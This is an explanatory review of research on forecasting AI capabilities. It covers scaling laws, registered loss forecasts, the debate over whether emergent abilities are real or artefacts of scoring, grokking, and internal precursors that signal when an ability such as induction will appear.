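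The observer can choose a summary, but only from those the system allows. In rule 184, a simple model of a one-lane road, each 1 is a car that moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a summary that separates empty road, moving traffic and jams, which a driver would want to know. Rule 146 also has a predictable summary, but few people would care about it.

### Minds greater than the forecaster's

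The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that people can foresee only so much about minds greater than their own. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence, and Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

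Vinge had met the problem as a science fiction writer. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the reference site Arbital, quotes his account of trying to write about a human with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. The article explains the difficulty using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play equally well by making those moves.

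Speed alone would not put a mind beyond our understanding. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, running very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight, and thinks the real break would come from minds that differ from ours as ours differ from a dog's. This claim about changes of kind resembles Popper's point about concepts that a forecaster lacks. In the same essay, Vinge still gives a range of dates for the change, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and predicts that automation will take over higher and higher levels of work along the way. He was unwilling to predict what would follow the change.

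### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, agrees that we can't predict a stronger mind's exact choices but argues that we can often predict their result. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky can't predict Kasparov's moves against a weaker grandmaster but expects Kasparov to win. A visitor to an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns a friend will take on the way to the airport, but can be confident that they will get there.

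Arbital uses a thought experiment to show that confidence that Deep Blue will win doesn't come from knowing its moves. Suppose you give a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You are equally unsure of either program's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely probably has a strength you missed if Deep Blue makes it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

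To predict the winner, you have to know the player's goal and what counts as reaching it. In one variant of chess, players try to lose all their pieces. Someone who could see that a player was brilliant, but didn't know which game was being played, could not predict how the board would look at the end.

Pretraining a language model has a known goal, reducing its error in predicting text, so Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to expect that error to fall. But new abilities, such as combining facts from two lists, are ways of reducing the error, so they correspond to the moves rather than the win. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems makes one ability part of the goal, and a forecaster can then expect better scores in mathematics, but still won't know how the model will solve the problems or what else it will learn as a result.

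A chess player's options, unlike a learner's, are also limited by the rules of the game. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a novice who can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. Predicting which new abilities will appear means considering what a system might do besides play chess, and no set of rules lists those possibilities.

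Observers can make some guesses about a system without knowing its goal. According to Arbital, someone who found a huge alien machine could recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to move energy without knowing what the machine was for, because moving energy is useful for many purposes. By the same reasoning, a network that predicts text will probably learn grammar, which helps with almost every sentence, before it learns skills that help with only a few. This reasoning is much weaker for rare skills, and it can't be applied to a skill that nobody has thought of.

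### Does learning have a predictable summary?

Nobody has proved that training a language model is irreducible. It may well be if the aim is to predict the exact final value of every parameter, since the only known way to get those values is to run the training. But developers rarely need to know them in advance. Two runs that start from different random parameters end with different final values, yet usually have almost the same average error.

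Pretraining loss may therefore be a predictable summary of learning, as pressure is of the air in a room. Or it might leave out most of what people want to know, like the summary of rule 146. General arguments about complexity can't settle which. Rules 22 and 30 have equally short tables, and mathematicians had to study rule 22 itself to find its formula.

Researchers studying learning also have to choose a summary of the system and check whether earlier measurements predict it. If they find none that works, as Israeli and Goldenfeld found none for rule 30, none may exist, or they may not have searched far enough.

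## The view that learning is regular and the jumps lie in the measurement

Several years before anyone argued about emergent abilities in language models, researchers found that a network's average error on examples kept out of training falls along a regular, predictable curve as the network gets more data or more parameters. People who think learning is predictable start from this curve. In their view, a network's abilities grow about as steadily as its error falls, and the sudden jumps come from how researchers score the tests.

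### A curve for the average error

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Joel Hestness and colleagues, 2017) measured how error falls with more data in vision, language and speech. In each area the error followed a power law, so multiplying the data by a given factor always reduced the error by the same proportion. If doubling the data cuts the error by a tenth, doubling it again cuts the remaining error by a tenth. Theorists had derived such laws before, but researchers had not agreed that they would hold across most uses of large networks.

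Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues pointed out in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) that knowing such a law exists doesn't tell anyone how well a particular model will do. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that a language model's pretraining loss follows a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the compute, in some cases over a range of more than ten million to one. The network's depth and width hardly mattered within wide limits, as one would hope if loss is a summary like air pressure.

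The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted one equation to the results:

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The other letters are constants calculated from the finished runs. The floor, E, is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because language is partly unpredictable. After "she ordered a", the next word could be "coffee" or "taxi", and no amount of training can determine which. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters to match the perfect predictor, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the extra error from training on limited text, and it shrinks as D grows.

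Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found that the published constants fit the data badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made things worse. Their corrected version is:

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text, the loss is 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53. If both numbers are 70 times as large, the loss is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.97. The perplexity falls from about 12.6 to 7.2, and according to the formula no model could get below 6.2. The larger model needs about 4,900 times as much compute, because compute grows with N times D. It is also well outside the range of the runs used to fit the formula.

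The larger model in this example is the size of a real one. Hoffmann and colleagues applied three methods, including this formula, to work out how best to use the compute that had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. All three indicated that a much smaller model trained on much more text would be better. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

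### Forecasts registered in advance

A curve fitted to finished runs only describes those runs until someone uses it to predict a new one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes two such predictions. For one, OpenAI fitted the curve L = aCᵇ + c, where L is loss, C is compute and c is the floor, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It did this shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a large body of the company's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of the training text.

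Others have since done the same. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a suite of openly developed language models. Before the largest run, the team registered a forecast of its final loss, which was accurate to within 0.2 percent and used 300 times less compute than the run. Such formulas also work outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted one to networks that learn from the sprays of particles produced in collisions. It predicted the loss of five models trained afterwards with a mean error of 0.26 percent.

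These results are excellent, but forecasting loss is harder than they suggest. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to only the lower-compute runs in the original data, and its predictions became noticeably worse when they tested it on runs with up to 50 times as much compute. Their own formula, which also accounts for how much text the network processes between adjustments, predicted loss more accurately in their experiments at up to 1,000 times the compute.

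A small error in predicted loss can also mean a large error in the predicted compute needed to reach a given loss. In the worked example, ten times more compute would lower the loss only from 1.97 to 1.92. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs and looked for versions of Hoffmann's formula that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit did. When they extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the versions' estimates of the compute required for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this difference arose because the standard procedure doesn't always find the best fit. But in an artificial example, even two fits within 1 percent of the best possible fit differed by a factor of about 75. A developer could therefore predict the next model's loss quite well and still be badly wrong about when models will reach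 a particular loss.

OpenAI's other forecast matters more for understanding because it concerned something people want a model to do, writing short Python programs. OpenAI predicted the average of the logarithm of the pass rate on a set of programming problems called HumanEval. The pass rate is the share of attempts that produce a working program.

The logarithm of the pass rate shows improvement even while successes are rare. Suppose a small model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, so that −ln(pass rate) is 6.9, and every tenfold increase in compute halves that number. The pass rate then rises from 0.1 percent to 3, 18 and 42 percent. Someone who let each model try once would probably see the first two fail, and might call a later success a jump.

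OpenAI based this forecast on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

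This was good early evidence that a developer can predict a useful ability in addition to an average error. But the formula covered only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in many attempts. GPT-4 reliably solved problems that smaller models already solved occasionally, which is a change of degree. OpenAI also said that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, one test requires models to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

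### Scores that suddenly left chance

In the year before GPT-4 came out, two papers presented evidence that abilities don't follow the smooth curve of the loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) accepted that loss is predictable but argued that specific abilities are not. One of its examples is three-digit addition by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

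The score on a single task can vary much more than the average across many tasks. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a whole season.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition of "emergent ability" that Krakauer and colleagues later examined, and listed many examples. The paper estimates that GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition and subtraction rose above chance when training used about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations.

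The Word in Context test is a more striking case. It asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. "Bed", for example, has different meanings in "river bed" and "hospital bed". Even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design might be the problem and proposed training a different kind of network. Google then trained PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and kept the same basic design. PaLM beat chance after about 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, roughly five times as many as Chinchilla, so the flat scores had led GPT-3's developers to suspect the wrong cause.

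Model size alone did not determine performance. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 and another Google model, both more than twice as large, did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training text might explain the difference.

### How scoring can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring had created many of these jumps. Their explanation starts with a model that steadily gets better at choosing each token. If each token is right with probability p, and mistakes are independent of one another, then the chance of getting n tokens right in a row is pⁿ. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

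| Chance that each token is right | Average error per token (−ln p) | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

A model in the first row gets half of the tokens right, but would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions. A researcher who saw only whole-answer scores would conclude that it couldn't do the task, and would then be surprised by the larger models. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes are not really independent. For example, one forgotten carry can occur alongside other errors. The formula still produces curves with much the same shape as the published jumps.

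"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this view on models from the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only exact answers earned credit, scores on longer answers jumped as the models got larger. Scoring the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct them showed smooth improvement. With many more test questions, even the smallest models got some answers exactly right, and more often than chance.

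Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the reported jumps. Two metrics accounted for over 92 percent of the jumps that researchers had identified there. One was exact string match, which gives credit only if the whole answer matches. The other was multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option, and none otherwise.

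Grading can hide progress even on multiple-choice questions, which have no long answer to get partly right. Suppose three models of increasing size give the right one of two options probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.55. Only the largest model favors the right option, so their grades are 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, falls gradually from 0.49 to 0.30 to 0.20. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore Google's LaMDA models on tasks where the multiple-choice grade had jumped, the jumps disappeared.

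The rescoring is better evidence than the 92 percent figure, because many of the jumps would appear under a widely used metric even if the metric didn't cause them. A few jumps may also be due to chance, since BIG-Bench has about 40 metrics and researchers had tested about ten model families on it, which gives tens of thousands of combinations of task, metric and model family to search.

Nobody had reported such jumps in networks that process images, so Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce them. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted a reconstruction as a success only if its error was below a cutoff they chose, the success rate rose sharply at a certain size. They produced another jump in networks that classify handwritten characters, this time by giving credit only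 when a network classified several characters in a row correctly.

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, took these results to mean that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded more cautiously that some of the reported abilities were probably mirages, and said that language models might have others that are real. The image experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

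Scores on multiple-choice tests have remained hard to predict. A follow-up paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), attributes the difficulty to the wrong options. If a model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options, it is marked correct when the other three have 0.2 each, but incorrect when one of them has 0.5. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as that of the right one.

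### When only a complete answer counts

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted this arithmetic but not the conclusion that all emergent abilities are mirages. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, posted on the blog Windows on Theory in December 2023, he imagines someone learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises suddenly from almost nothing to near certainty. Height is a good measure of the athlete's progress, but success in the race depends on clearing the hurdle.

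Much reasoning can fail because of a single error. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a program with one wrong line may not run. Partial credit for correct digits can mislead even in simple arithmetic. If the right answer is 7,921, then 7,922 and 2,921 each have one wrong digit, but the first is off by 1 and the second by 5,000.

Success rates change more sharply on longer tasks. To have a 50 percent chance of completing 10 steps without a mistake, a model has to get each step right 93.3 percent of the time. For 100 steps, it needs 99.3 percent. When accuracy per step rises from 93.3 to 99.3 percent, grading single steps shows a modest improvement, but the success rate on a 100-step proof rises from 0.1 to 50 percent.

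A sharp change can still be predictable. If reliability on each step follows a steady trend, a forecaster can extrapolate it and calculate when the success rate on the whole task will rise sharply. This is the best defence of the view that learning is regular, because it applies even if partial credit doesn't matter. But the forecast for each step must be accurate. A forecaster who expects a reliability of 0.90 per step when the true figure is 0.95 will predict a 35 percent success rate on a ten-step task, when the real rate is 60 percent. On a fifty-step task, the prediction will be 0.5 percent and the real rate about 8 percent.

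Barak's more serious objection is that people often can't break a task into simpler, predictable parts before they have solved it. A researcher can measure how often a small model gets each step of an addition right, because the steps are known, but can't do the same for a proof that nobody has found. Barak concludes that even someone who can predict a model's loss exactly may not be able to say which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute can't. This is a modest version of Popper's point about content, and it applies most strongly to the abilities that would be most surprising.

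### Smooth curves found afterwards

Schaeffer and colleagues chose their smooth metrics after other researchers had reported the jumps. A forecaster would have to choose the metric first, fit a curve to small models only, and then predict the size at which exact answers will become common. The GPT-3 family was poorly suited to such a test. Only four sizes were publicly available, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a smooth curve drawn across that gap is hard to check.

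Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the error on the correct answers was falling even in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they could not use the falling error to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. OpenAI's coding forecast did succeed, on problems that its small models could sometimes solve.

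A smooth score may also measure something other than the ability in question. If the model with one list of married couples and another of birthplaces learns that Lisbon is the most common birthplace, it will give Lisbon a higher probability when asked where Anna's spouse was born. Its average score will improve, even though it is no closer to looking up her spouse, Ben, in the second list. When it does start to combine the lists, its average score may change gradually or abruptly. Researchers have since reported thresholds that remain even with smooth metrics.

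Even when a smooth metric removes a jump, the argument is only about how suddenly the ability arrived. The smallest GPT-3 models could almost never add three-digit numbers and the largest usually could, regardless of how the models in between are scored. The ability is new either way, although forecasters have more chances to notice it if it develops gradually.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* presents a simple formula that predicts test accuracy directly from the training budget, while *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no single family of curves fits every task.

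## The view that sharp changes are real but have causes that can be measured beforehand

Some jumps remain no matter how researchers score the test, and several groups have looked for causes that could be used to predict them. The most complete success involves a network simple enough for mathematicians to calculate its whole course of learning in advance.

### Steps that follow from the data

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies how a network learns the properties of things, for example that a canary can fly. The network has two layers of parameters and only multiplies and adds. It can't represent anything that a single layer couldn't, but the second layer changes how it learns.

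Suppose the network has to learn about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, and the plants have roots. Only the canary flies, only the salmon swims, only the oak has bark, and only the rose has petals. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks a table of these properties into separate distinctions. It gives each one a strength, s, which measures how much of the pattern in the table it accounts for. Here the distinction between animals and plants is about 1.7 times as strong as the one between the canary and the salmon.

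If the network starts with almost no knowledge and its inputs are roughly uncorrelated, it learns each distinction separately, along this curve:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a is how much of the distinction the network has learned by time t. It starts at a₀, which is close to zero, and rises to s. The constant τ sets the overall speed of learning. Setting a to s/2 and solving for t gives the time at which the network has learned half of the distinction:

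half-way time = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the network has learned half of a distinction of strength 2 at time ln(1,999)/4 = 1.90, and half of one of strength 1 at time ln(999)/2 = 3.45. The learning comes in steps, because when the network has learned 90 percent of the stronger distinction, it has learned only 12 percent of the weaker one.

Making a₀ smaller can make the steps arbitrarily sudden relative to the wait before them. If a₀ is a thousand times smaller, the stronger distinction reaches half-way at time 3.63 instead of 1.90, but the climb from 10 to 90 percent still takes only 1.1. A single-layer network shows no steps, and both distinctions reach half-way at about 0.69.

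The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. Once the network in the example can separate animals from plants, but before it can tell the canary from the salmon, it scores both 0.5 on "can fly". The salmon's score rises to that level and later falls back to zero, although the data never change. Saxe and colleagues compare this to young children saying that worms have bones, although nobody has taught them this.

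Someone who had the table of properties could therefore predict everything about each change, including when it would happen and what the network would learn. But the calculation finds the distinctions, so the forecaster learns them before the network does, much as MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster invents the wheel by predicting it. Such a table is easy to draw up for four living things, but nobody can draw one up for everything in a language model's training text, and language models do more than multiply and add. The order of learning seems to carry over to more complicated networks. In an earlier simulation, one of them separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual species.

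### A late jump from memorising to generalising

A network can also memorise its training examples perfectly and only much later begin to solve new ones. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes this in small networks that learned arithmetic that wraps round, as hours do on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. One network trained on half of a division table for 97 numbers, each represented by an arbitrary symbol. It got nearly all of these examples right within 1,000 steps of training, but showed very little sign of solving the other half until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to master it. Power and colleagues called this delayed jump grokking.

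The jump doesn't always happen. For one formula, x³ + xy² + y, the networks only memorised their training examples in the time allowed, even when they trained on 95 percent of the table. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in networks that learned from images, text and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Other researchers have seen it in networks that learn to combine separate facts.

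Someone who watched only the scores would have had almost no warning. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, therefore looked inside a network that had learned to add numbers that wrap round at 113. They found that it turned each number into a set of angles, added the angles, and read off the answer, as if turning the hand of a clock. They then went back through the training run and measured how well the network would have done if it had used only this method:

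- For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised and hardly used the method.
- From about 1,400 to 9,400, the method took shape gradually, while the error on new sums stayed high.
- From about 9,400 to 14,000, the network shed its memorised answers, and the error on new sums suddenly dropped.

So the visible jump came after thousands of passes of steady internal progress. Barak describes a similar result on the blog Windows on Theory. A network's error on a simple logical task drops abruptly, while its weights on the relevant inputs grow more gradually.

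These measurements explain the jump very well, but they did not predict it. Nanda and colleagues had to know which angles the finished network used before they could look for them earlier in training, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages.

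### Predicting behaviour that nobody had seen

A theory of why grokking happens can give better predictions. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) starts from weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking every parameter slightly. Under this rule, training gradually favours whichever method gives confident answers with smaller parameters. Memorising requires larger parameters as the number of examples grows, while a general method does not, but the network takes longer to learn the general method.

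Suppose memorising takes one unit of resources per sum, while the general method takes 1,500 units in total. With 3,000 sums, the network memorises first because that is quicker, then switches to the general method because it takes fewer units, and we see grokking. With 1,000 sums, memorising takes fewer units, so the network does not switch. The critical amount of data is 1,500 sums, where both methods take the same number of units.

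Varma and colleagues used this reasoning to predict two things that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported. The first was that a network could lose its understanding. A network that had already generalised should return to memorising if it was trained further on fewer examples than the critical amount, even though it saw nothing new. They called this ungrokking. They also expected the change to be sharp around the critical amount and the strength of the weight decay not to affect the final score. As predicted, accuracy on new sums fell sharply around the critical amount, from near perfect to near zero, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided.

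The other prediction was semi-grokking, in which a network trained on close to the critical amount of data ends up with a mixture of the two methods and a middling score. The theory allowed this but did not require it. Of 200 networks trained on slightly different amounts, at least six clearly ended this way, including one that got 83 percent of new sums right.

This is similar to Mendeleev's prediction of germanium. Varma and colleagues already had the concepts of memorising, generalising and efficiency, and their theory implied a combination that nobody had observed. The six cases are modest support, because the researchers had to run many networks to find them, but ungrokking is excellent evidence for the theory.

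The theory is incomplete, because grokking also occurs without weight decay, as it did in the network that took a million steps to learn division. Varma and colleagues suspect that training tends to keep parameters small even without weight decay, though less strongly. They also can't explain why the wait gets so much longer when there is less data, so the theory is much better at predicting whether a network will generalise than when it will. In one of Power and colleagues' experiments, removing another 1 percent of the data lengthened the typical wait by 40 to 50 percent.

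### Varied data and repeated data

The critical amount in Varma's theory is a number of examples. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found a threshold that depends on how varied the examples are.

Raventós and colleagues gave networks a task like working out the prices in a shop that sells eight products. Each receipt lists the quantities a customer bought and the total, which includes a small random error. The network sees up to 15 receipts from one shop and has to predict the total on the next. It can either work out which shop in its training data the receipts came from and recall that shop's prices, or calculate the prices from the receipts. Only the second method works properly for a new shop. The researchers could calculate exactly what each method would predict, so they could tell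 which one a network's answers resembled.

When the training data covered up to about 64 shops, the network behaved as if it was recalling prices, doing very well on those shops and badly on new ones. As the number of shops grew, its answers moved towards those of the general method. Adding more receipts without adding more shops pushed the network towards recall and made it worse at new shops, until the number of shops passed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Beyond that, the extra receipts made it better at new shops.

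A system that takes in far more data of the same kind may therefore become worse at new problems. A forecaster could not predict whether it will get better or worse from either the amount of data or the training goal alone. Recalling prices would have given a lower training error at every number of shops, so someone who reasoned only from the goal would have expected recall throughout.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of products doubled, from about 16,000 shops for 8 products to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32, so someone who had measured the first two could have made a good guess at the third. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, and a smaller network had a lower one, between 2,048 and 4,096 shops. But Raventós and colleagues found these thresholds by training networks, and had no theory to predict them. It is also unclear how to apply the result to ordinary text,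 because nobody knows how to divide the text into tasks and count them.

### Runs that differ only by chance

In all of these cases, a property of the data determines whether a change occurs. But two networks with the same design and data can still turn out differently, because each starts from different random values and may be trained on the examples in a different order. The starting point for these random choices is called the seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that many jumps come from this randomness.

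Researchers trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes the scores fell into two groups, one high and one low. The share of runs in the high group rose gradually as the models got larger.

A gradual rise in the chance of success can look like a jump. Suppose a successful run scores 90 percent, a failed run scores 0, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10, 40, 60 and 90 percent. The average score over many runs rises steadily, from 9 to 36, 54 and 81 percent. But a researcher who trains one model of each size will most likely get 0, 0, 90 and 90, and may conclude that the ability requires a model of at least the third size. Another researcher using different random seeds might get 0, 90, 0 and 90.

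This partly answers Schaeffer and colleagues, who had traced many jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the model's error on its worst token, which varies continuously, and the models still fell into two groups. Averages across models change smoothly, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but an individual model either has the ability or lacks it.

An experiment on grammar shows the difference more clearly. To turn "the dog that can swim is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A cruder rule, moving the first auxiliary verb, would produce "can the dog that swim is hungry?" Zhao and colleagues trained models on questions that fitted both rules, along with other sentences that gave some evidence for one or the other. They then tested the models on sentences like this one, where the two rules produce different questions.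 Among models with the same six-layer design and the same training data, chance determined which rule each one learned, and most got every test question right while some got every one wrong.

They also tested larger models, though less directly, because training a large model from scratch 80 times costs too much. They scrambled the last part of an existing model with half a billion parameters and retrained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds. When the questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, the models split into two groups. A model three times the size, retrained on the same mixture, consistently did about as well as guessing or better. However, most of the split was between models that had learned to answer in the required format and models that had not, and learning the format involves very little understanding.

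If Zhao and colleagues are right, a good forecast for a single model should be a probability. They also found a real threshold well below the size at which most runs succeed. In the addition task, one-layer models never handled the longer numbers, and successful runs first appeared suddenly at three layers. To detect this threshold, a developer would need to train many small models rather than one of each size.

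### What changes inside the network

To improve on a probability, a forecaster has to find what separates the runs that succeed from those that fail. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in Pythia, a set of public language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They studied five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size.

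These models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. For example, to continue a sequence that has appeared before, the model has to find the earlier copy and use what followed it.

All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to complete a repeated sequence. Some smaller models never did, and the others learned it at very different times. In each successful run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same time, several attention heads changed from attending to all earlier tokens about equally to attending to the relevant ones.

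To test whether the change in attention caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the last saved copy of a model from before the jump and gave up to 16 of its heads the attention patterns that the same heads had after the jump. The earlier copy then recovered most of the later copy's performance on the task. This is strong evidence that the model already had most of what it needed and was held back by attending to the wrong parts of the input.

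The jumps may be less sudden than they seem, because the models were saved only every 1,000 steps for most of training. The study also followed one test question at a time, and different questions of the same type became solvable at different times, so an average over many questions would rise more gradually. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were elementary.

Baherwani and colleagues also used artificial tasks to find out what makes an attention pattern hard to learn. In one, each output depended on a fixed subset of the input bits, and the model had to discover which bits. It could learn any subset when there were 8 input bits, but with 32 it almost always failed to learn the subset within 10,000 steps unless the subset was a single bit or all of them. One likely reason is that there are only 70 ways to choose 4 bits from 8 but about 600 million ways to choose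 16 from 32. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the right bits, models learned tasks on which they had otherwise made almost no progress.

A forecaster who knows which parts of the input the model will need to attend to could use this to estimate which abilities will come late. It doesn't help predict which of ten identical models will learn first, and an attention pattern can't be copied from a later model until that model exists.

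### Forecasting one run at a time

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when individual training runs would acquire an ability called induction. After reading "Kuala Lumpur" once, a model with this ability predicts "Lumpur" when "Kuala" appears again, even if it has never seen the name anywhere else. A transformer does this in two stages. One attention head marks each token with the token before it, so "Lumpur" carries the mark "Kuala". When "Kuala" appears again, a second head finds the token with that mark and copies it. The second head depends on the first, so the formation of the first is a natural precursor, meaning a measurable internal change that comes before the ability.

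Researchers already knew some of the factors that affect when induction heads emerge. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) shows that the timing depends on how much text the model processes between adjustments to its weights, how long each stretch of text is and how often pairs of tokens repeat. But these factors are the same for runs that differ only in their random seed, so a prediction based on them would be the same for all of those runs.

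Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. For each run, Howe compared the step at which the first head passed a fixed level with the step at which induction appeared. The rank correlation was 0.977, where 1 would mean that both events happened in the same order across all 30 runs. The median warning time was 975 steps, about 15 percent of the training.

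The pretraining loss ranked the runs equally well (correlation 0.977), but its median warning was only 50 steps, so in effect it detected the change as it happened. A high correlation alone is therefore poor evidence of a useful forecast, and Howe also reports the length of the warning.

The 0.977 is also easy to overrate because the 30 runs were fairly similar. Guessing step 6,525 for every run would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. The precursor made considerably narrower predictions possible. Howe fixed a rule that the ability would arrive between 825 and 1,125 steps after the precursor, then tested it on new runs. The rule was right for all 10 runs of a wider model and for 9 out of 10 runs in a different artificial language.

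### False alarms

To test the precursor for false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not acquire the ability. Some were trained on text without repetition, which gave them nothing to learn induction from, and others had only one layer, which is too few. There were no false alarms in these runs.

Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one even when nothing repeats. The first head is useful on its own there, so it should form whether or not induction follows. As Howe had predicted before running the test, the precursor gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction was impossible.

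Requiring a second sign at the same check, a slight early improvement at copying repeated text, eliminated the false alarms. This second sign also gave some false alarms when used alone. In ten runs where induction appeared, the two signs together correctly predicted the order in which the runs would acquire it, a median of 1,900 steps in advance. The combination works because it follows the mechanism more closely. A head that tracks previous tokens can have many uses, but if copying is also improving, the model is probably using that head for induction.

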